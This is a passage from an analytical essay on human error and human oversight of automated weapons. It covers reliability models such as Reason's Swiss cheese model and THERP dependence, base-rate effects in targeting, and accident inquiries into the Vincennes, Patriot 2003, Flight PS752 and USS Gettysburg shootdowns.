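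Reason (2000), in *Human error*, a short paper for doctors, groups errors with deliberate violations of procedure as "active failures", the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the system. He also describes the *latent conditions* behind these acts, which come from decisions by designers, builders, managers and the people who write procedures. Some, such as fatigue, understaffing and time pressure, make errors more likely. Others leave lasting weaknesses, such as alarms that people don't trust and procedures they can't follow. Latent conditions may lie dormant for years, and even sound decisions can produce them.

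In Reason's best-known idea, the Swiss cheese model, a hazardous system has several layers of defence, including automatic shutdowns, trained people and written procedures. Each layer has holes that open, close and move. If a hazard gets through one layer, another usually stops it, and harm happens only when holes in all the layers briefly line up. In the earlier hypothetical case of the farmer's bulldozer, software matched the wrong kind of vehicle, nobody had checked whether farmers were at work in the square, and jamming had cut the link that might have let the crew intervene. Fixing any one of these might have saved the farmer.

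Reason thinks errors are to be expected "even in the best organisations", but he observes that they follow patterns and that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people. Managers can change those circumstances, which is a reason for optimism. He cites a study of aircraft maintenance in which investigators judged about 90% of quality lapses blameless, so punishing the technicians would not have addressed most of the lapses. He advises making dangerous errors rarer and, because that will never wholly succeed, building systems that can tolerate the errors that remain.

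The model explains how several defences can fail together but gives no way to calculate how often they will. This limits its use for weapons, because an officer who has added a second approver to a targeting procedure needs some idea of how much safer the procedure has become.

### When the second check repeats the first

Suppose two officers check each proposed target, and each wrongly passes 1% of the bad ones. If their errors are independent, both will pass one bad target in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01), so adding the second officer appears to make the procedure a hundred times safer.

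Engineers who assess nuclear power stations learned to distrust that multiplication. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out a method called THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. It breaks a job into tasks, gives each a probability of error, and combines them. It also raises the probability that someone will fail at a task if the previous task has gone wrong. There are five levels of dependence, each with its own formula. If k is the second person's ordinary error rate, the rule for "high dependence" is:

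Chance that the second check fails, once the first has = (1 + k) ÷ 2

With k = 0.01, that gives 0.505. The two officers then both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.505, or about once in 200 cases. This is about fifty times the rate found by multiplying their individual error rates.

| Dependence between the checks | Formula for the second failure | Second failure, if k = 1% | Both fail about once in |
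|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 1% | 10,000 cases |
| Low | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 6% | 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 15% | 660 |
| High | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 50.5% | 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

The formulas look more exact than they are. Yang and Park (2026) report in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the handbook's developers documented no basis for the weights and recommended revising them when data became available. Engineers kept using the original weights for more than four decades.

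Yang and Park tried to estimate dependence from an experiment in which students started up a simulated reactor. They used students because professional operators hardly ever made errors on such a simple simulator. For eight pairs of actions, they compared how often participants failed at both with how often they failed at the earlier one. The estimates ranged from about 20% to 100%, compared with 50% for THERP's "high" level. None was close to zero, but they are very rough, because each pair had only 12 to 16 trials and one or two double failures, and the researchers had to assume the basic error rate.

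Their analysis also suggested that dependence was weaker when the two actions used different parts of the display. This result is preliminary and concerns students and reactors, but it fits common sense about targeting. If the second officer looks at the same drone video, with the same software label on the vehicle, and knows that a colleague has already approved the attack, the two checks have much in common. An officer elsewhere who starts from a different source and does not know the first answer is more likely to catch a mistake. In 2021 the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published a newer model for analysing how a first failure changes the circumstances in which people perform later actions. It seems right to analyse approval procedures in the same way.

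A second check may even do harm. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out that backups can encourage people to take risks, because everyone assumes the backup will work. An officer who knows that two others will check the target after her may check it less carefully herself.

### When real targets are rare

How often an alarm is right depends on how common real targets are among the things the sensor sees, as well as on how good the sensor is. Suppose a drone surveys 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are military targets. Its software flags 95% of the real targets (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95% of everything else (its specificity). On average, it would flag between 9 and 10 targets and about 50 other vehicles, so about 16% of its alarms would be right, although many people would call the software "95% accurate"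 and assume that 95% of them are.

On average, it flags 9.5 of the 10 real targets. It also flags 5% of the other 990 vehicles, which is 49.5. So:

Share of alarms that are right = 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 49.5) ≈ 16%

About five alarms in six are false, even though the software is working properly, because there are so many civilian vehicles that a small error rate among them produces more alarms than a high success rate among the targets. If half of the 1,000 vehicles were military, 95% of the same software's alarms would be correct. An accurate test result from a range full of tanks can therefore be badly misleading about how the software will perform on a road outside a town. For the same reason, an error rate reported for targeting software, such as those in press reports about Gaza, is hard to interpret unless the report says whether it is a share of the alarms or of all the objects the software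 examined.

This is a good argument for having a person check the alarms. If an operator reviews all 59 with the same 95% accuracy, and her errors are independent of the software's, she will approve about 9 real targets and between 2 and 3 false ones, so nearly four-fifths of the targets she approves are real. But if the software's classification tends to influence what she sees, THERP's high-dependence rule raises her false-approval rate from 5% to 52.5%. She then approves about 26 of the false alarms, and only about a quarter of the targets she approves are real. The first operator prevents about 47 wrongful attacks and the second about 23, but an outsider who knew only that "a human approves every strike" could not tell the two cases apart.

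### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

None of these calculations shows that every complex system will eventually fail badly. The best-known argument of that kind comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. According to *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow 2012), the parts of some systems interact in ways that no designer expected and no operator can understand in time, which Perrow calls *interactive complexity*. These systems are also *tightly coupled*, so a failure in one part spreads quickly to others. Small failures are bound to happen in such a system, and occasionally two or more will combine and bring the whole system down, even though everyone is trying hard to be safe. Perrow calls this a "normal accident" because the system's structure produces it, though it may still be very rare.

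Perrow's claim is narrower than "every system fails". He does not count Chernobyl or Fukushima as normal accidents, because he thinks managers caused them by ignoring warnings and evading rules. The abstract of his earlier article *Fukushima and the Inevitability of Accidents* had presented Fukushima as one of the unpredictable, cascading disasters that normal accidents produce. By December 2012, however, the plant's operator had admitted that it knew of the earthquake and tsunami dangers, and Perrow no longer considered the disaster unpreventable.

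Perrow also thinks that complexity need not be dangerous. Engineers can divide a system into modules so that a failure in one does not spread, and test each module separately. He would abandon a system only if it could cause a catastrophe and engineers could not divide it this way.

A group of researchers based mainly at Berkeley and the University of Michigan studied organisations that did dangerous work with remarkably few accidents, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants. According to Reason's summary of their findings, staff in these "high-reliability organisations" expect errors and constantly rehearse how to recover from them. When something goes wrong, they look for a fault in the wider system instead of making a local repair. Control is hierarchical in routine work but passes to the experts on the spot in an emergency. *High reliability organizations*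 (2019) adds that these organisations use several independent channels for communication and decisions. The Berkeley and Michigan group saw human variability as partly a safeguard, because people adapt to events that no procedure covers.

Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This was a hard test for the pessimists because the safety record seemed excellent. Political leaders had required the armed forces to keep the weapons always ready for use and never allow an accidental detonation or an unauthorised launch. Sagan searched the history of the Cuban missile crisis, the warning systems and a 1968 bomber crash in Greenland, and found near-accidents unknown to outsiders.

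In the abstract of a conference paper, *Limits of safety*, he gives three reasons why such organisations cannot be perfectly safe. Extra safety devices often bring hidden faults that disable several defences at once. Tight coupling makes one failure lead quickly to others. People in the organisation also have their own interests, which limit how much it learns from accidents. The Greenland crash illustrates the problem with extra devices. The bomber was there partly as a backup, to watch an early-warning radar station, and its crash near the station could have caused the kind of false alarm it was meant to rule out.

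Sagan sided more with Perrow, but he concluded that the military had performed with more success than anyone should have expected, though "with less success than we knew" (quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). Leveson and colleagues note that the near-misses he describes may show either how lucky everyone was or how well the remaining defences held.

Their broader objection is that both theories rest on vague definitions. If complexity and tight coupling lead to accidents, nuclear weapons and airliners should have terrible safety records and mining should be fairly safe, but the reverse is closer to the truth. Perrow admitted that he may have inferred how complex some industries were from how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular. Designers can also often choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control is safe largely because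 its designers divided the sky into sectors and required enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake.

The criticism of Perrow's predictions is fair, but the nuclear record is weaker evidence than it looks. Leveson and colleagues observe that there had been no accidental nuclear detonation in more than sixty years. If the risk had been a steady 1% a year, the chance of sixty years without a detonation would still have been 0.99^60, or about 55%. A record of that length rules out a very high risk, but it is consistent with a risk that most people would find alarming.

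They are also right that the optimists chose favourable cases. The carriers were operating in peacetime, when a captain could postpone flying in bad weather, and their crews had nearly complete technical knowledge of a process that changed slowly. In war, a carrier's safety competes with its mission, and new weapons arrive before anyone fully understands them. In Reason's model the holes in the defences line up by accident, but an enemy uses jamming and decoys to make holes and tries to line them up.

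On aircraft carriers, even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this is safe because the aircraft goes round again, usually in empty sky, so the sailor doesn't need to know about the wider situation. A rule that anyone can say stop would suit a loitering munition much better than a Phalanx gun. Calling off the munition is often safe because the target will probably still be there later and the munition can keep circling or destroy itself, but stopping a Phalanx from firing at an incoming missile may let the missile sink the ship.

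Perrow's two properties also help explain why people can control some weapons much more than others. A gun that leaves its crew two seconds to intervene is very tightly coupled, while a munition that circles for twenty minutes with a working video link has plenty of slack. Commanders remove that slack if they connect the munition to other sensors and shooters so that one false identification passes automatically to all of them. They can also add slack, for instance by requiring a pause between detection and attack. These design choices partly determine how much control a crew has, even when no one making them has considered that effect.

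### What automation leaves for the operator

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explains why automating people's work often makes the remaining human work harder. Her examples came mostly from chemical plants and similar industries. People make errors, so a designer may reasonably want to give their work to a machine, and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over if it goes wrong.

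Citing research on vigilance that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can help, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

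Taking over is difficult too. Skills decay without practice, so an expert who has spent a year watching a machine may have become a beginner. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called to the controls by an alarm lacks that feel, and is likely to need more skill than usual because something unusual has happened. The machine may also have masked the problem by compensating for it until it no longer could, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

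Bainbridge's most serious irony concerns people who must approve a computer's decisions. An organisation installs a computer because it can weigh more information than a person can, and faster, but then asks a person to check its decisions. The person cannot repeat the calculation in the time available and can judge only whether the answer seems acceptable. If human judgement was good enough for that, there was less reason to install the computer. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Someone who approves targets suggested by software that has combined thousands of phone records and images is in much the same position, and may go along with the software. Later researchers have measured this tendency, which is called automation bias.

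Bainbridge recommended that people who supervise machines regularly practise manual control, or train in a good simulator, and that computers make decisions at a speed and by methods an operator can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would work, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She also thought the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training, because its operators rarely experience failures. Armies that buy automation to save on trained staff may therefore save less than they expect.

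### Errors after the operator has gone

Some weapons have no operator once they are in flight, but people still built them and decided where to send them. Bainbridge observed that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems. A later review, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, concludes that removing operators does not remove the potential for human error.

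People can make ordinary slips, lapses and mistakes when they build and prepare a munition that finds its own targets. An engineer may set the matching software to accept too weak a resemblance. The people who collected the software's training images may have included very few pictures of bulldozers. A staff officer may draw the search area from an old map that shows a field where there is now a housing estate. A technician may load last month's target library or mount the camera slightly out of alignment. These errors happen days or years before the attack, and the people who make them may never learn what followed.

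Moving errors in this way also changes how they are distributed, even if the average error rate stays the same. If 1,000 gunners each fire one shot, with a one in 1,000 chance of choosing the wrong target, the expected number of wrongful attacks is one. If 1,000 munitions run the same software, with a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a fault that makes them all attack the wrong target, the expected number is also one. But the gunners will probably cause none, one or two wrongful attacks, whereas the munitions will almost certainly cause none but could cause 1,000. However, a software team that finds the fault can correct every munition at once, which nobody can do with 1,000 gunners.

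Better engineering can eliminate some of these errors. A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument, verified by a computer, that a program satisfies its specification. For a munition, it might establish that the software never commands a dive outside the programmed boundary or after the time limit, provided that the hardware works and the position data are correct. Such a proof gives a stronger guarantee about the code than any number of test flights could. It does not establish that the officer drew the boundary in the right place or that the software identifies tanks correctly.

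The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, shows how a program can be correct and still cause a disaster. As Leveson and colleagues describe it, the craft's legs produced brief false signals when they unfolded during the descent, which was normal. The programmers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. The legs, the engines and the software had all performed as specified. A proof that the code met its specification would have succeeded without preventing the crash. Leveson and colleagues use the case to separate reliability, which means doing what the specification requires, from safety, which means avoiding unacceptable losses. Under this distinction, a munition that mistakes bulldozers for tanks and hits every one can be highly reliable but unsafe.

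### Could machines make fewer errors than soldiers?

Human error will remain somewhere, but there might be less of it. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that future machines could obey the law of war better than soldiers do, though he doesn't expect them to be perfect. In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, he proposes judging a machine by whether it can do better than soldiers at avoiding civilian casualties.

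Arkin gives several reasons for thinking it possible. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait when a soldier would shoot first. It can carry sensors better than human eyes and combine information from many sources faster. Engineers can build it without fear or anger. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He thinks this habit contributed to an American warship shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot could also watch the soldiers beside it and report any crimes they commit.

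Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq to show how much room there is for improvement. About 10% reported mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreatment as those with low levels.

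This evidence is disturbing, but it mostly concerns violations rather than mistakes. A soldier who kicks a prisoner knows that the man is a prisoner. A machine without anger would not kick him, which is an advantage, but that does not mean it could tell a prisoner from a fighter, or a farmer from a man planting a bomb. A machine would also carry out unlawful orders that some soldiers would refuse, so some violations may shift from soldiers to commanders.

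Noel Sharkey's *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) concentrates on that missing ability. Arkin had designed an "ethical governor", software meant to stop a robot from using force unlawfully. Sharkey objects that it depends entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet developed. The governor could check whether an attack on a civilian was forbidden, but another system would have to recognise the civilian. Arkin largely accepts this. He lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain, and says it is too early to know whether his project will succeed.

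Some of Sharkey's claims about the technology have dated, since he was writing about the cameras and vision software of 2012. His objection about defining civilians has lasted better. To program a machine to spare civilians, somebody has to specify what a civilian is, and the law provides no definition that a programmer could turn into code. Additional Protocol I defines a civilian as a person who is not a combatant and leaves the rest to human judgement. This makes the difficulty with proofs worse, because the program has no complete specification to satisfy.

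Sharkey makes a similar point about proportionality. The easy problem, he argues, is choosing the weapon and angle of attack that will do the least harm nearby. The hard problem is deciding whether the attack is worth that harm. American forces already used software for the easy problem. If 200 children are in a school near the target, such software might find a bomb that would kill only 50. It cannot determine whether destroying the target justifies 50 deaths, and more accurate calculations would not help, because people disagree about the answer.

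Arkin's argument is more persuasive for narrower tasks, and he has suggested limiting such weapons to specialised missions, such as guarding a perimeter. At sea, where there are few civilians, software that uses speed and path to distinguish a missile from an airliner may well make fewer errors than a frightened crew. Sparrow reviews the debate between Arkin and his critics in *Robots and Respect*. He finds the case that these weapons are evil in themselves weaker than some opponents have claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban. His objection is about respect for the people killed, so it would remain even if machines made fewer errors.

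It would take a lot of work to test whether machines make fewer errors than humans. To be 95% confident that a weapon's error rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 realistic trials without an error. The RAF's trials of Brimstone involved 22 missiles. Testers would also need to reproduce the mix of civilian and military objects found where the weapon will be used, but that mix differs from town to town and an enemy can change it.

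A lower error rate might not mean fewer deaths, either. If soldiers carry out 100 attacks and get 2% wrong, they make two wrongful attacks. If a machine gets only 1% wrong but is so cheap and quick that the army uses it for 500 attacks, five will be wrongful. Arkin's test should therefore include casualties over a whole campaign as well as errors per attack.

Even a machine that made far fewer errors than soldiers would not necessarily work best alone. Suppose it wrongly selects 1% of the civilian objects it examines, and a soldier would wrongly approve 5% of them. People and programs tend to err in different ways, and if their errors were fully independent, both would be wrong about the same object only once in 2,000 cases, compared with once in 100 for the machine alone. However, the soldier would also reject some genuine targets. For the errors to be independent, the soldier would have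 to look at the object before seeing the machine's answer, which a ship's crew with two seconds to respond cannot do.

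## What accident investigations found

Crews of air-defence weapons have sometimes had several minutes to examine a target and still shot down the wrong aircraft. In the best-known cases, investigators worked out what the crew saw, what they took it to mean, how long they had and who fired. These findings are some of the best evidence of how human approval fails in practice, but they need careful reading because armed forces usually investigate their own people and equipment.

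### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers that track many aircraft at once. The captain, Will Rogers, turned the firing key, so Aegis did not launch the missiles on its own.

Investigators could reconstruct events almost to the second because the Vincennes had recorded its radar data and the buttons its operators pressed. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, while the ship was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. An operator briefly detected an identification signal that the crew associated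 with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the airliner had not sent it. His equipment sent identification requests to aircraft within a zone that he had to move by hand. He may have left the zone over the airfield, where a military aircraft could have replied.

One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label. The crew broadcast warnings on two emergency frequencies and got no answer. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off because the aircraft was giving off no radar signals that would confirm a threat. Then, although the aircraft was climbing inside its normal air corridor, an operator began to report that it was descending towards the ship and speeding up. Rogers decided to fire when it was between nine and ten miles away, seven minutes after the ship first detected it and about four minutes after he heard of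 a possible threat. General George Crist, the regional commander, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision.

The radar data on the airliner's height were correct throughout. The operator's console would have shown the altitude rising. So would the console of the officer advising Rogers on air threats, who passed the report on without checking it. Medical experts suggested that the operator had experienced "scenario fulfilment", the habit that Arkin hopes robots will lack. Convinced that an F-14 was attacking, the operator may have rejected altitude readings that did not fit.

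Several people could have caught the mistake, but their checks were not independent. Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached that conclusion separately. Rogers had also moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, which left an inexperienced officer in a post that would normally have provided a second check.

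Crist thought the false report might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that, because the airliner was heading for the ship and not answering, and an aircraft at its true height could still have attacked. Crowe's argument is more troubling for anyone who relies on human approval, because if he was right, Rogers might have killed the same 290 people even with a correct altitude reading.

The investigators found no culpable conduct, and Crowe held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. But he also wanted better displays. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude as it changed. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air-defence systems, describes another possible source of confusion. Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier.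 Anyone who looked up the old number would have found a descending aircraft. "Human error" is a fair description of what happened on the Vincennes, but the design of the displays made the error easier to make.

### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

Fifteen years after people wrongly overrode good data in the Vincennes case, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system accepted bad data. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

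Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where targets are far easier to misidentify. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to work through each engagement, and after crews used the mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on it.

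Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The battery's screen had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, got no reply and fired in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules of engagement.

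The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. Programmers had based the description of an anti-radiation missile on weapons from around the world, instead of those Iraq was known to have, and it was broad enough to fit a Tornado starting its descent. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably because it lost power, and the crew did not know. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method, which all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

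The inquiry also criticised the training, in which Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. Most of the factors were latent conditions in Reason's sense. The summary lists "autonomous" operation as a factor, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that it fired without its crew.

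Commanders responded by letting batteries stay in automatic mode but keeping their launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before a missile was launched. On 2 April the system registered a false ballistic missile track, which engineers later attributed to radar interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes that the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it. The Register (2004) reported that the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

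It is hard to say who decided to shoot down the F/A-18. The officer gave the order that caused the launch, but apparently did not know, or had forgotten, that it would. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. The new procedure required a human act before every launch as a safeguard, but the person who performed that act thought it meant something else.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. The clues that the track was false look obvious to someone who knows the outcome, but the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

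### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005) examined Patriot's performance over the whole campaign and found that crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none of the missiles did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, so friendly flights outnumbered hostile missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

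The Board thought the 60 or so Patriot units in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two mistaken attacks would be a tiny fraction of those observations, but they were 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements. As in the hypothetical drone survey of 1,000 vehicles, the share of mistakes was high largely because real targets were so rare.

The Board blamed three shortcomings. The friend-or-foe system performed very poorly, as it had in earlier exercises. Units did not share enough information about the airspace. The largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but there was no such attack in this war. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

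Hawley agrees that the Army had trusted the machine naively, but he is less confident that operators can fix the problem. He quotes a general's description of their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that people do such work badly. American rules required "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined it, and in Hawley's experience officials accepted little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as meeting the rule. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

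After the second shootdown, the Air Force took over all authority to fire Patriots. This prevented further mistakes, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, so the change also took the Patriots out of action. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. The Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not substantially lengthen the training, and according to Hawley, the same kinds of mistake still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

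Hawley has a stake in this account because the Army ignored his warning about its use of automation, which he made in an unpublished 1992 paper. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board independently criticised the way operators were trained to trust the system. Hawley does not oppose all automatic fire. He thinks a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who insist on checking everything.

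### The South African gun and Flight PS752

In October 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during an army exercise at Lohatlha, South Africa, and killed nine soldiers. Some early accounts suspected the gun's computer, while others pointed to a mechanical fault, and the cause is still disputed. The accident is often cited as a case of a machine killing people by itself. Nobody chose to fire at those soldiers, and nobody controlled where the shells went. But if a mechanical part failed, we can learn very little from the accident about software that selects targets, because a machine can go out of control without being autonomous.

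An Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 with a Tor-M1 missile system shortly after it left Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing 176 people. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq, and its air defences were on the highest alert for retaliation. Iran's civil aviation authority later reported that the crew had moved the launcher without realigning it. Its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees as a result, so an airliner climbing away from the airport appeared to be somewhere else.

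A person then decided to fire. Bode and Watts cite an Iranian commander's account that the operator had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles, mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, and tried to get authorisation but could not get through. He had about ten seconds to interpret the data. Bode and Watts say it is unclear whether the system was in manual or automatic mode, but they think the official story suggests manual mode, because airliners and cruise missiles fly so differently that the software would probably not have confused them.

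The misalignment explains only part of the mistake. It would have made the system show the wrong direction for the airliner, but not the wrong speed or height, and experts quoted by Bode and Watts think these should have suggested a civilian aircraft. With a minute to spare, an operator might have noticed this. The technical fault, the warnings, the lost connection and having only ten seconds to decide all made the wrong decision more likely, but the operator could still have chosen not to fire.

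### The Gettysburg

Such mistakes have continued despite better displays and decades of experience. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also uses Aegis, fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected and survived, and the other narrowly missed. The jets were flying from the carrier Harry S. Truman, which belonged to the same strike group as the Gettysburg. Business Insider reported from the Navy's investigation that the cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen. The crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

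Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a quick series of missteps that night, following a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy's summary, carried by Seawaves, mentions a lack of integrated training. The Navy has a veto procedure for a possible attack on its own side, the code word "bittersweet", but commanders saw the disaster coming too late to use it.

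The investigators were much harder on the Gettysburg's captain than their predecessors had been on Rogers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, they judged the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". In 1988, Crowe had concluded that Rogers had "no other prudent or responsible course". Some of this difference is justified, because Rogers faced an unknown aircraft that ignored warnings, while the Gettysburg's captain fired on jets from his own strike group. But what an inquiry counts as reasonable may also depend partly on who suffered the losses. Rogers's victims were passengers on an Iranian airliner, while in the Gettysburg case the Navy lost one of its own aircraft.

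### Has operators' control become nominal?

Bode and Watts argue that human control over air-defence weapons has often become "meaningless". They catalogued 28 systems and examined the Vincennes case, the Patriot shootdowns, Flight 752 and Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Buk missile destroyed over Ukraine in 2014. They write that engineers automated one task after another until operators had a small but impossibly difficult role. An operator may formally make the final decision but lack the time, knowledge or view of the situation to question the system's output.

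Bode and Watts set three conditions for real control. Operators need to understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the system's proposal instead of just trusting it. Bode and Watts also worry that if states spend decades treating a few seconds of supervision as adequate, that practice may set the real standard for human control, even if diplomats in Geneva write a different one.

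The F/A-18 shootdown fits this argument very well, the Tornado shootdown fairly well, and the other cases less well. On the Vincennes, the machine's altitude data were right, and a glance at a console would have corrected the report. The crew that shot down Flight 17 were apparently using a launcher without its usual command vehicle and radar support, and nobody has established how much of the process was automatic. Bode and Watts also treat the 1983 destruction of a Korean airliner as a similar case, but a Soviet fighter pilot shot that one down, and frightened people can make the same mistake with little automation.

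Operators have also held fire correctly. The frigate USS Sides was near the Vincennes in 1988 and had the same radar data, but its captain held fire because the airliner had not behaved like a combat aircraft. The comparison is imperfect because the airliner was heading for the Vincennes, which was also fighting gunboats, so the captain of the Sides had an easier decision.

Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) opens with a more famous case, from the night in September 1983 when a Soviet nuclear-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. He reasoned that a real attack would involve many more missiles, and ground radar did not confirm the launch. He could not have ordered a counterattack himself, so nobody knows whether he prevented a war, but he did stop a false alarm from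 being passed up the chain as a real attack.

Petrov had minutes rather than seconds to decide, a reason to doubt the machine and another sensor to compare it with. Those conditions are close to the ones Bode and Watts set, so his case supports their standard. It also counts against the view that human control is always nominal, but Bode and Watts claim only that it has become nominal in some situations. That claim is well supported for automatic modes and engagements lasting a few seconds.

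Holding fire can also be the wrong decision. In May 1987 the captain of the frigate USS Stark chose not to engage an Iraqi jet that his crew had been watching. The jet fired two missiles into the ship and killed 37 sailors. The Navy then gave its captains more freedom to shoot first, and Rogers was operating under those rules a year later. Rules that make people quicker to fire reduce the risk of failing to stop an attack but increase the risk of firing on something that poses no threat, and this tradeoff remains however much control humans have.

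### What inquiries miss

Accident inquiries can show how human control fails but not how often it works, because nobody convenes one when an operator recognises an airliner and does not fire. The third aircraft that the Gettysburg's crew targeted is on record only because they had already shot down another. Five investigated shootdowns could be the operators' failures in ten false alarms or in 5,000, and the inquiries cannot show which. Even the Defense Science Board's unusually complete figures count flights and missile launches but not how often a Patriot crew stopped a bad engagement.

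Inquiries can also be too quick to blame individuals. Time's *Blaming men not machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared the Vincennes investigation would discredit Aegis, and that the leaked findings blamed the sailors instead. Bode and Watts think this happens often, because it is easier to accept that a person was imperfect than to reconsider an expensive type of weapon. But the 1988 investigators cleared the captain and recommended changes to the displays, although the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that they faulted one officer for not verifying what he told Rogers. The opposite danger is that a list of eight contributory factors, even if accurate, can leave nobody answerable for any of them.

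Some of these findings would have been quite different without recordings. In the first official account of the Vincennes shootdown, Crowe said the aircraft was diving outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that investigators later contradicted him on both points. Several crew members sincerely remembered a descent, and without the ship's recorded data, their memory might have become the official version. In 2020, the head of Iran's civil aviation organisation at first called a missile strike on Flight 752 scientifically impossible.

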